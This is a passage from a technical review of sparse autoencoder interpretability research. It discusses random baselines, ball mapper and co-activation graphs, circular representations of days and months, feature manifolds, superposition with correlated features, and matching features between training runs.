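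In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values throughout training, and another did the same with the encoder directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

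The team trained most of these on the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Their main result is that the baselines match ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Much of this match comes from the soft-frozen version. The fully frozen decoder detected concepts as well as an ordinary SAE in one setting (0.70 for both), but it explained only 58% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts.

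The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any other direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 with a concept is 29 standard deviations above chance. Two features that learned the same component would have a cosine of about 0.36, so this dictionary could have real clusters. The fully frozen decoder is the better null model for a plot because its geometry is random by construction. Its features still detect concepts, so a structureless map of decoder directions doesn't show that the features are useless.

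Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Even a perfect map of the directions in such a dictionary could show little about the features that generated the data. The team present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not of SAEs themselves.

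Trained SAEs do beat random ones at some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match equivalent terms between databases, and compares an SAE with 131,072 features to a random encoder of the same size. On biomedical terms, the SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that reaches 1 if the correct match always comes first. The random encoder was an imperfect control. Its average number of active features was about the same as the SAE's (123 and 128), but its median was only 50, and 11% of its features never fired on the calibration sample. For a map based on co-activation, a null model would need to match each feature's firing rate as well as the average number of active features.

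### Ball mapper

A graph can record closeness in the full space without giving each feature a position on a page. Ball mapper does this in three steps:

1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick a feature that no ball covers yet and draw a ball around it, which takes in every feature within the radius. Repeat until the balls cover all the features.
3. Draw each ball as a node, and link two nodes if their balls share a feature.

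Suppose five features lie in a plane at angles of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 120 degrees, and the algorithm works through them in that order:

| Radius | Balls | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | {0}, {20}, {40}, {60}, {120} | None |
| 25° | {0, 20}, {20, 40, 60}, {120} | One, through the feature at 20° |
| 65° | {0, 20, 40, 60}, {60, 120} | One, through the feature at 60° |

Ball mapper is a simplified version of Mapper, an older method from topological data analysis. Mapper sorts the features by a function, such as how often each one fires, and divides the function's range into overlapping intervals. It then clusters the features within each interval and links clusters that share members. Mapper's users must choose the function, the intervals and a clustering method, whereas ball mapper uses only a distance measure and a radius. With either graph, researchers can colour each node by the average activation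 of its features on a text, and compare two texts without moving the nodes.

SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool built by Yan and colleagues, includes a ball mapper view of the Gemma 2 2B features whose layer-by-layer UMAP maps appeared in the previous section. They match feature explanations to concepts from two lists. One has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, and the other, compiled with help from a language model, has 1,683 concepts from eight academic subjects. An explanation matches a concept if the cosine similarity between their text embeddings is above 0.5.

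In one ball, all three features were about music albums. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours in the full space, but UMAP had obscured how close they were. Another ball held features for sugar, honey and bees, and connected the food features to the animal features. A search for "fox" kept returning a feature for Fox News, whose nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in the first layer and more clearly grouped in the last.

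That last observation isn't circular, because the explanations determine only which features appear, and their positions come from the decoder directions. It does depend on the explanations being right, and Yan and colleagues name this dependence as their main limitation. The music album case proves that UMAP hid one close pair. Measuring neighbourhood recall on the same features would show how often this happens, which a few chosen examples can't.

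By default, the tool estimates a radius from the distribution of all pairwise distances, then reduces it by 10% at a time until no ball holds more than five features. Smaller balls share fewer members, so this limit could also be partly responsible for the many small clusters that the ball mapper view showed in the middle layers.

### Networks of features that fire together

Sometimes the decoder directions have little structure. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers that learn from gene activity in single cells. Geneformer treats a cell as a text and each gene as a token. The SAEs on its 18 layers had 82,525 live features in 1,152 dimensions, and UMAP plots of their decoder directions were shapeless clouds.

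Kendiukhov cites the average cosine between decoder directions, 0.0007, as evidence that they are nearly perpendicular. But positive and negative cosines cancel, so the average can be close to zero even when many pairs are far from perpendicular. The average *absolute* cosine ranged from 0.033 to 0.040 across layers, about 40 to 70% higher than the roughly 0.024 expected for random directions in 1,152 dimensions, though still far from any obvious clustering.

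To look for structure in firing patterns instead, Kendiukhov calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of features over 4 million token positions:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i) is the share of positions where feature i fires, and P(i, j) is the share where features i and j both fire. Each SAE had 4,608 features and 32 were active at a time, so a typical feature fired on 0.7% of positions. Two independent features with that rate would fire together about 196 times and have a PMI of 0. If they fired together four times as often, their PMI would be 2.

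Kendiukhov linked pairs whose PMI exceeded a threshold that shuffled data would pass less than 0.1% of the time. With 10.6 million pairs per layer, about 10,600 links could arise by chance. The graphs had roughly 330,000 to 450,000 links, so if the threshold works as intended, only about 3% of them are due to chance.

The Leiden algorithm then searched each graph for modules, which are groups with more links among their members than expected from each member's total number of links. It found 141 modules in Geneformer, 6 to 12 per layer. The six at the first layer corresponded to the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control and the cell's internal skeleton. scGPT had 76 modules across its 12 layers.

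The decoder directions barely reflected these modules. Pairs of features within a module had higher cosines than pairs from different modules, but only by 0.075 standard deviations on average. In a random draw of one pair of each kind, the pair from within a module would have the higher cosine about 52% of the time. But the average module had nearly 600 features, and averaging over so many pairs could hide tight groups of five or ten. To test for such groups, one could count how many of a feature's ten nearest decoder directions belong to its own module.

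It is less certain how much biology the modules contain. Kendiukhov labelled each feature with known biological processes, using the 20 genes that activate it most strongly. Each position in Geneformer is one gene, so features that fire at the same positions fire on the same genes and will tend to get the same labels. This alone would produce some agreement between modules and biology. Kendiukhov also cautions that a few modules cover at least 96% of the features, so an unlabelled feature is almost bound to share a module with labelled ones.

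Similar networks exist for language models. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) note that Clarke and colleagues had used Jaccard similarity to link features within a layer, and had found communities and hub-and-spoke structures. Winnicki and colleagues built their own network from a biology textbook and a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features. They first removed features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook language by comparing the biology text with textbooks on history and geology. They then linked features that occurred in the same sentences, keeping only each feature's strongest links.

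When they drew the network and shaded it by activity, the features active in each chapter formed a compact region, and those active in its sections formed smaller areas within it. The layout didn't use the chapter divisions, but they influenced which features survived the filter, which favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or sections. For a fair null model, they could shuffle a text's sentences between chapters, apply the same filter, and check whether compact regions still appeared.

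### What graphs distort

Choosing the radius for ball mapper is difficult when the directions are nearly perpendicular. In the structureless dictionary of 16,384 features, all the cosine distances lie between 0.88 and 1.12. At a radius of 0.88, every feature is alone in its ball. At 0.95, a typical ball has about 130 features, and at 1 it has half the dictionary. Most of the change from isolated points to a single connected graph therefore happens within a narrow range of radii, and a graph drawn at one radius doesn't show how close it is to either extreme. Drawing the graph at several radii shows which links persist as the radius changes.

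Sharing a ball is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. With a radius of 0.3 in cosine distance, every member is within about 46 degrees of the centre, so two members on opposite sides can be 91 degrees apart and have nothing in common except their closeness to the central feature. A path through several balls is even weaker evidence. Yan and colleagues found a chain of overlapping balls from mathematics to computer science, but a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two topics.

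A threshold on co-activation raises different problems. PMI gives high scores to rare features: if two features fire 100 times each in 4 million positions, firing together just once gives them a PMI of 8.7. Jaccard similarity gives low scores to pairs with very different firing rates. Keeping each feature's strongest links, as Winnicki and colleagues do, prevents common features from dominating, but it also links features that have no close partners, much as UMAP does. The links also depend on the unit of text. Two features that never fire in the same sentence may both fire in every chapter, so they have no link in a sentence graph and the strongest possible link in a chapter graph.

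Community detection with the Leiden algorithm also requires choosing a resolution. Kendiukhov left it at 1, and a higher value gives more, smaller communities. Leiden assigns every feature to a community, even in a random graph, where the communities reflect accidental differences in link density. Running it on shuffled activations shows how distinct accidental communities look, and repeating it at several resolutions shows which features stay grouped together.

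Drawing the graph on a flat page brings back many of the distortions of a projection. A force-directed layout treats links as springs, so each of Kendiukhov's modules forms a compact patch. The patches are not independent evidence for the modules, because the same links produced both. SAE Semantic Explorer offers a force-directed layout and another that places each ball at the average UMAP position of its members, which carries over UMAP's errors. In both layouts, the links are correct for the chosen radius wherever the nodes lie, so they are a safer guide than distance on the page.

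## Clusters, circles and curves found in the full space

Some claims about dictionary geometry rest on calculations in all the original dimensions, with plots used mainly as illustrations. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of scales, from the shape of the whole cloud of decoder directions down to groups of four points. It studies Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

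### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues measured how much the decoder directions vary along each principal component. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with no structure, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a largest variance only about 1.1 times the hundredth largest.

In the real dictionaries, variance fell roughly as a power of the component's rank. The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, so on the fitted line the first component has about 9 times the variance of the hundredth (100^0.47). At layers 0 and 24 the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, a ratio of about 3. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but this is a guess, since many features sharing a few broad topic directions would produce the same spectrum.

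A stretched cloud may not contain clusters. To test for them, the team estimated the cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, from the distances between near neighbours. They subtracted this from the entropy of a normal distribution with the same covariance, so a larger difference should mean more clustering. They report strong clustering, particularly in the middle layers, but also describe the difference as *smaller* there, which by their definition would mean less clustering. The printed formula for the normal distribution's entropy also lacks a factor of ½ before the sum of the log variances. That may be a misprint, but the trend across layers is hard to trust until someone recomputes it. The power-law result doesn't depend on this trend.

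### Regions of features that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions. They ran the model on 50,000 documents, took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each, and recorded which features of a layer 12 dictionary fired in each block. They then scored every pair of features by co-activation and applied spectral clustering, which splits a network into a chosen number of groups with few strong links between them. They formed these groups, which they call "lobes" after the lobes of the brain, without using the decoder directions.

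With two lobes, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other contained features for English text. With three lobes, the English features split into one lobe for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. To check these labels, the team ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block.

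They then tested in two ways whether the lobes show up in the decoder directions. First, they clustered the features again, this time by decoder cosine similarity, and compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which averages 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on a held-out 20% of the features. Of five co-activation measures, phi gave the best match on both tests. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random decoder directions.

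Those figures leave almost no doubt that the lobes and the directions are related, but they don't measure how strongly. With 16,384 features, even a weak relationship would lie many standard deviations from chance. Firing rate could explain part of the relationship. Two features can have a high phi only if they fire about equally often, so phi tends to group features by frequency, and frequency may affect decoder directions too. Shuffling the lobe labels only among features with similar firing rates would test this.

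Kendiukhov's modules in the gene models, by contrast, were barely visible in the decoder directions. The two studies used different models and also counted different kinds of co-occurrence. Kendiukhov counted features that fire at the same position, while the other study counted features that fire in the same 256-token block, so its counts mostly reflect shared topics.

### Small clusters and feature splitting

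Lobes contain thousands of features. Researchers often find smaller families with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. It first finds each feature's core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance between two features with the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This moves features in sparse regions away from all the others. Finally, it links features in order of distance and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of distances.

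The share of features that HDBSCAN labels as noise matters as much as the clusters it finds. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature whose neighbours are close only by chance is at a cosine distance of about 0.92 from the nearest one. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, that distance is about 0.86 for a dictionary of 25,000 features. HDBSCAN should label most such features as noise, so the clusters could cover only a small part of the dictionary.

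Distances between features in thousands of dimensions are very similar, so analysts often run UMAP before clustering with HDBSCAN. This weakens the evidence considerably, because UMAP pulls even isolated features towards whichever features happen to be nearest. HDBSCAN may then find dense regions that UMAP created, and it will label fewer features as noise. Such clusters are convincing only if their members also have high cosine similarity in the full space and the same procedure doesn't produce similar clusters from random directions with the same covariance.

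Many tight clusters probably come from feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary of about 4,000 had three base64 features. One fired mainly on the letters, one on the digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of a million features became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million.

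Splitting one feature into several can lower the training loss. Suppose a concept has direction p, of length 1, and each variant of it adds a vector of length 0.5 that is perpendicular to p and to the vectors the other variants add. A single feature in direction p leaves 20% of each activation's squared length unexplained. With a separate feature for each variant, the dictionary explains all of it and still needs only one active feature per input. The variants' directions have a cosine of 0.8 with one another and 0.89 with p, so they form a tight cluster where a smaller dictionary had one point. The size of a cluster therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

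### Parallelograms

In the word-embedding example from the first section, man, woman, king and queen form a parallelogram, because the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen. If the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, the four points form a trapezoid. To find such shapes among SAE features, Li and colleagues calculated the difference between every pair of decoder directions and clustered the differences, but they found mostly noise.

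They then looked at activations in early layers, where many features correspond to single tokens. They used pairs of words with a known relation, such as a country and its capital. Quadruplets made from two such pairs weren't close to parallelograms either, partly because of word length. At layer 0, the main direction of variation among the differences between paired words' activations mostly reflected how much the two words differed in length.

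Differences in word length can hide a relation between words. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", and "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". Suppose the step from country to capital is 1 along one axis, and each letter adds 0.2 along a perpendicular axis. The two steps are then (1, −0.2) and (1, −1.4), with a cosine of 0.73. Removing the length axis raises the cosine to 1.

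To remove such distractions, the team used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the variation within each group. After LDA, the differences formed much tighter clusters, one for each relation. However, LDA was given the relations as labels, and if there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, it can separate even randomly assigned groups. Fitting LDA on some pairs and checking the parallelograms on others would guard against this. The improvement concerns activations, so it doesn't reverse the negative result for decoder directions.

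### Days and months in circles

The best-known shapes found with SAEs are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They call a multi-dimensional representation reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Points spread around a circle are irreducible because the horizontal position limits the possible vertical positions under any rotation of the axes.

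An SAE can't represent a circle with one feature. Two features could span the plane, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. In a toy experiment, an SAE with ten features spread them around the circle and used only a few for each point. Engels and colleagues therefore expected a circular concept to appear as a group of features with similar decoder directions, and searched for such groups in three steps:

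1. Cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, reconstruct activations using only the features in that cluster.
3. Run PCA on these partial reconstructions and look for irreducible shapes, by eye or with a numerical test.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 of the clusters. Days of the week, months of the year, and years of the 20th century each lay around a circle in the right order. These three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 features to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clearly irreducible shape that they could interpret.

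The seven days of the week can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so a search through many planes could find the correct order by luck. The twelve months can be arranged in about 20 million ways, so luck is very unlikely to explain their correct order.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The team then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

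Intervening on the plane found by clustering SAE features also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the intervention left the original answer's logit 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When the team reused both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the SAE cluster captured something the model uses.

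The intervention averaged away the rest of the activation, so it showed that the circle is enough to determine the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. GPT-2 has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite later work by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using that circle for the computation.

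### Seven states or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that positions between the seven days on the circle are also meaningful. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously through the week.

Gupta and colleagues tested that idea in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps. In Llama, moving activations at layer 2 hardly changed the output near each day's average but changed it quickly between averages. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Other researchers had taken similar smooth changes as evidence of a continuous ring, but they too had intervened at a late layer.

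The team then measured how much a small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and higher between them. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around activations that occur in ordinary text, so the pattern suggests that the model rarely produces activations on the arcs between days. Part of the pattern came from the output scores for the weekday names, but a weaker version remained after the team removed those scores.

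Time of day lay almost entirely outside the plane of the circle of days. In Llama, naming a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved days by similar amounts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates early from late, which lies outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

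In sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved from one day's position towards the centre of the circle, not around it towards the other day. These sentences therefore didn't produce points on the arcs between days either.

In ordinary web text, activations for the days of the week form seven distinct clusters once the effect of context is subtracted. Before this correction, activations for the same day were widely scattered in the plane, which seemed at first to be evidence against seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six and found that the context mostly shifted all seven together. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

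The evidence for seven states is stronger than the evidence for a continuous weekly cycle. But days of the week are discrete, so they are unlikely to show continuity. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

### Curves cut into pieces

Temperature, age and colour do vary continuously, and researchers call the curve or surface along which an activation moves as such a concept changes a feature manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a paper from Goodfire, ask how an SAE divides a manifold among its features. They describe three regimes:

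| Regime | Features that fire along the manifold | How those features fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few everywhere | They tend to fire together |
| Shattering | Different features on different stretches | They tend to exclude one another |
| Dilution | Many redundant features with overlapping ranges | Some pairs fire together and others exclude one another |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which each feature covers a patch of the manifold. In the paper, these features are compared to neurons in the hippocampus, each of which fires when an animal is in one part of a room.

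Capture is the most compact arrangement. A circle lies in a plane, so two features plus an offset can reproduce every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture must occur if the reconstruction is accurate, some k features span the manifold's k dimensions, and no two features in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity above 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, that limit is 1/3. Real dictionaries contain many pairs above it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee capture in practice. The proof also assumes that an ideal method, rather than a trained encoder, chooses which features fire.

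The team studied the regimes using artificial activations built from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, placed in 128 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could fire at once. Capture was best with about four active features. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, the SAE entered dilution. The shapes need only about 126 dimensions in total, so this test was much less crowded than a language model's residual stream.

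Real SAEs were in the dilution regime. Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour, days and years. For each concept, they added features one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. Accuracy kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the curve for years, some features covered a decade, while others fired on years with the same last digit. An accurate automatic label for one of these features could fail to show that the feature belongs to a curve.

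Tiling also resembles feature splitting. Suppose n features are spaced evenly around a circle and only one may fire at a time. The largest squared error is sin²(180°/n), which is 6.7% with 12 features and 1.7% with 24. A larger dictionary can keep reducing the error by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, so the number of arcs doesn't indicate the number of concepts. Another training run could divide the circle at different points.

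A cluster of related features may therefore represent a single continuous variable, and the average similarity of its members is a poor way to tell whether it does. The table gives the decoder cosines for 12 features spaced evenly around a circle. In the right-hand column, all 12 also share a component as long as the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues found something similar in the day and month clusters, where an overall "intensity" direction varied the most.

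| Steps apart on the circle | Circle alone | Circle with a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 (opposite) | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all pairs | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The features on the circle alone would look unrelated by their average cosine, although each has two close neighbours. Linking each feature to its nearest neighbours, as Engels and colleagues did in Mistral, would join all 12. If the circle had only five features, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.31 and the same procedure would miss the group.

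Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder cosine is the wrong measure for finding these groups. They fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to the pattern of which features fire:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features fire together more often than their firing rates and their links with other features would explain, and negative if they do so less often. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same manifold. A method based only on joint firing would miss features that cover separate stretches of a manifold.

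The team compared five similarity measures on the top three features each for colour, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine failed. Nine features are a very small test, and their selection may have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. If the team picked each feature to explain variation that the earlier ones had not, the features would tend to have dissimilar directions. Decoder cosine had earlier revealed the day and month circles, whereas clustering by Jaccard similarity had turned up nothing interesting there.

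The Ising method also found groups without using labels. In one Llama SAE, it recovered temperature, colour and political bias, along with a new group that seemed to track how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The paper calls this kind of recovery unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the couplings.

One can test whether a cluster represents a continuous variable by plotting each member's activation against that variable. The members' ranges should overlap and follow a sensible order, and inputs with intermediate values should land between the existing points. One can also change the activation along the curve and check whether the output changes smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues got smooth changes when they moved between days at layer 19, but the weekday experiments at layers 2 and 28 suggest that smoothness partly depends on how close the intervention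 is to the output.

### Does superposition explain the arrangement?

In the simplest account of superposition, a network spreads feature directions out only to limit interference, so it doesn't matter which features are next to each other. Some interpretability researchers argue that findings like the ones above show this account is incomplete. They imagine a copy of an activation space in which the same features fire on the same inputs, but each has a new, randomly chosen direction nearly perpendicular to the others. The copy has the same list of features and about the same interference, but the days of the week no longer form a circle, and any later computation that depends on the circle would fail. On this view, a list of feature labels leaves out part of what the network represents, and although a published decoder matrix includes that information, it doesn't explain it.

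The search through thousands of clusters in GPT-2 and Mistral turned up only a handful of clear circles, which limits how common such shapes can be among the groups people can recognise. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic were already known to use circles, so one objection is that researchers found circles in these models because they were looking for them. That doesn't explain the circles that exist, or the much more widespread tendency of related features to have similar directions.

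A stronger reply is that superposition produces these arrangements by itself once the features are correlated, as they are in real text. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that correlations distort the regular shapes in their toy networks, and that they had no full theory of the result. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the effect in a small autoencoder. Its input was a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and it had to compress this list into far fewer dimensions and then restore it. Each word i had a direction wᵢ, and the network restored its value fᵢ as

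f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other words. In the simple account, this sum is only noise. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, giving them similar directions makes the presence of "December" count as evidence for "Christmas". The interference then helps the reconstruction.

A network that exploits correlations between words also needs smaller weights than one that filters out interference. Filtering requires directions of length about 1, so 10,000 words need a total squared length of about 10,000. A network that exploits correlations perfectly needs a total equal to its number of dimensions, such as 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours exploiting correlations. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, words formed clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters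 faded at 800 dimensions and came back when weight decay was added.

The months also formed a circle, which can be derived by hand from a simple assumption about their correlations. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and is stronger for nearby months, then the main directions of variation, apart from a component that all the months share, are the two slowest waves around the year, a cosine and a sine. These place month j at (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12)), so the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. PCA on the raw word counts, without a neural network, produced the same circle.

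Prieto and colleagues explain the arrangement of features using correlations that come from the text, not from the network's weights. Pointing to similarities between the features' directions would only restate the geometry, because the dot products between all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement, apart from a rotation. However, the autoencoder Prieto and colleagues use only has to reconstruct its input, while a language model has to compute with what it represents. Nobody has yet shown that correlations in text account for the arrangement of features in a large model. Prieto and colleagues also recognise that some structure can arise without correlations, when a feature represents a value instead of the presence of something.

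The simplest account of superposition, in which neighbours are arbitrary, can't be right for these dictionaries. A broader version that includes correlations may well explain where the clusters and circles come from, but not whether a model uses them. A circle that starts as a by-product of word statistics can still become part of a computation, and the interventions on days and months suggest this happened in Mistral and Llama. For most clusters in most dictionaries, nobody has run such an intervention.

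## Matching features between dictionaries trained on the same activations

Feature numbering is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two training runs first have to work out which features correspond. This is easiest when both dictionaries are trained on the same activations, because they share coordinates and are learned from data containing the same concepts. How well features match in this case gives a rough upper limit for harder tasks, such as matching across layers.

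### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

Suppose dictionary A has two features, dictionary B has two, and their decoder cosines are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in A the partner with the highest cosine. Both A1 and A2 go to B1, and B2 has no partner. A one-to-one matching has to use each feature exactly once. Taking the largest value first pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total of 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.0. The other pairing gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best total without trying every pairing. For dictionaries with decoder directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ, it chooses the one-to-one pairing π that maximises

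Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so matching dictionaries twice the size takes about eight times as long. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

The matching with the highest total similarity can pair a feature with its second most similar feature, as happened to A1. It also pairs every feature, including those with no real counterpart, so researchers discard pairs below a cutoff, usually a cosine similarity of 0.7. In practice the two methods give similar results. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbours.

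Some studies, including the one by Song and colleagues and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), use the absolute value of the cosine, which counts two opposite directions as a perfect match. But feature activations are never negative, so features with opposite decoder directions add opposite vectors, and a network can use such a pair for two different concepts.

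Like any cosine similarity, a matching score should be compared with a random baseline. For the closest match among 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, that baseline is about 0.15. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when training compute is limited, an SAE's reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the random level.

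### How many features two runs share

The 30% overlap mentioned earlier, for SAEs on Llama, was at the low end of Paulo and Belrose's results. Their main experiment used the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features.

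The cosines of the matched pairs had two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for pairs with little in common. Paulo and Belrose report an average cosine of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't. The two peaks make the 42% figure less arbitrary than it would be if the cosines had a single broad peak.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some never would. The features that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight, and the rarest had none. Many features without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner, with a cosine of 0.10, fired on word fragments.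 A single dictionary therefore lacks some interpretable features that would appear in another run's dictionary.

The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were allowed to fire at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 found an overlap above 90%, but with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good design and training can make dictionaries consistent. They report an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This average isn't directly comparable with the 42% figure, which is a share of features. But Paulo and Belrose's average cosine was lower even among the pairs on which their two matchings agreed, so Song and colleagues' runs probably did resemble each other more. The two studies used different models,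 dictionaries and training, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

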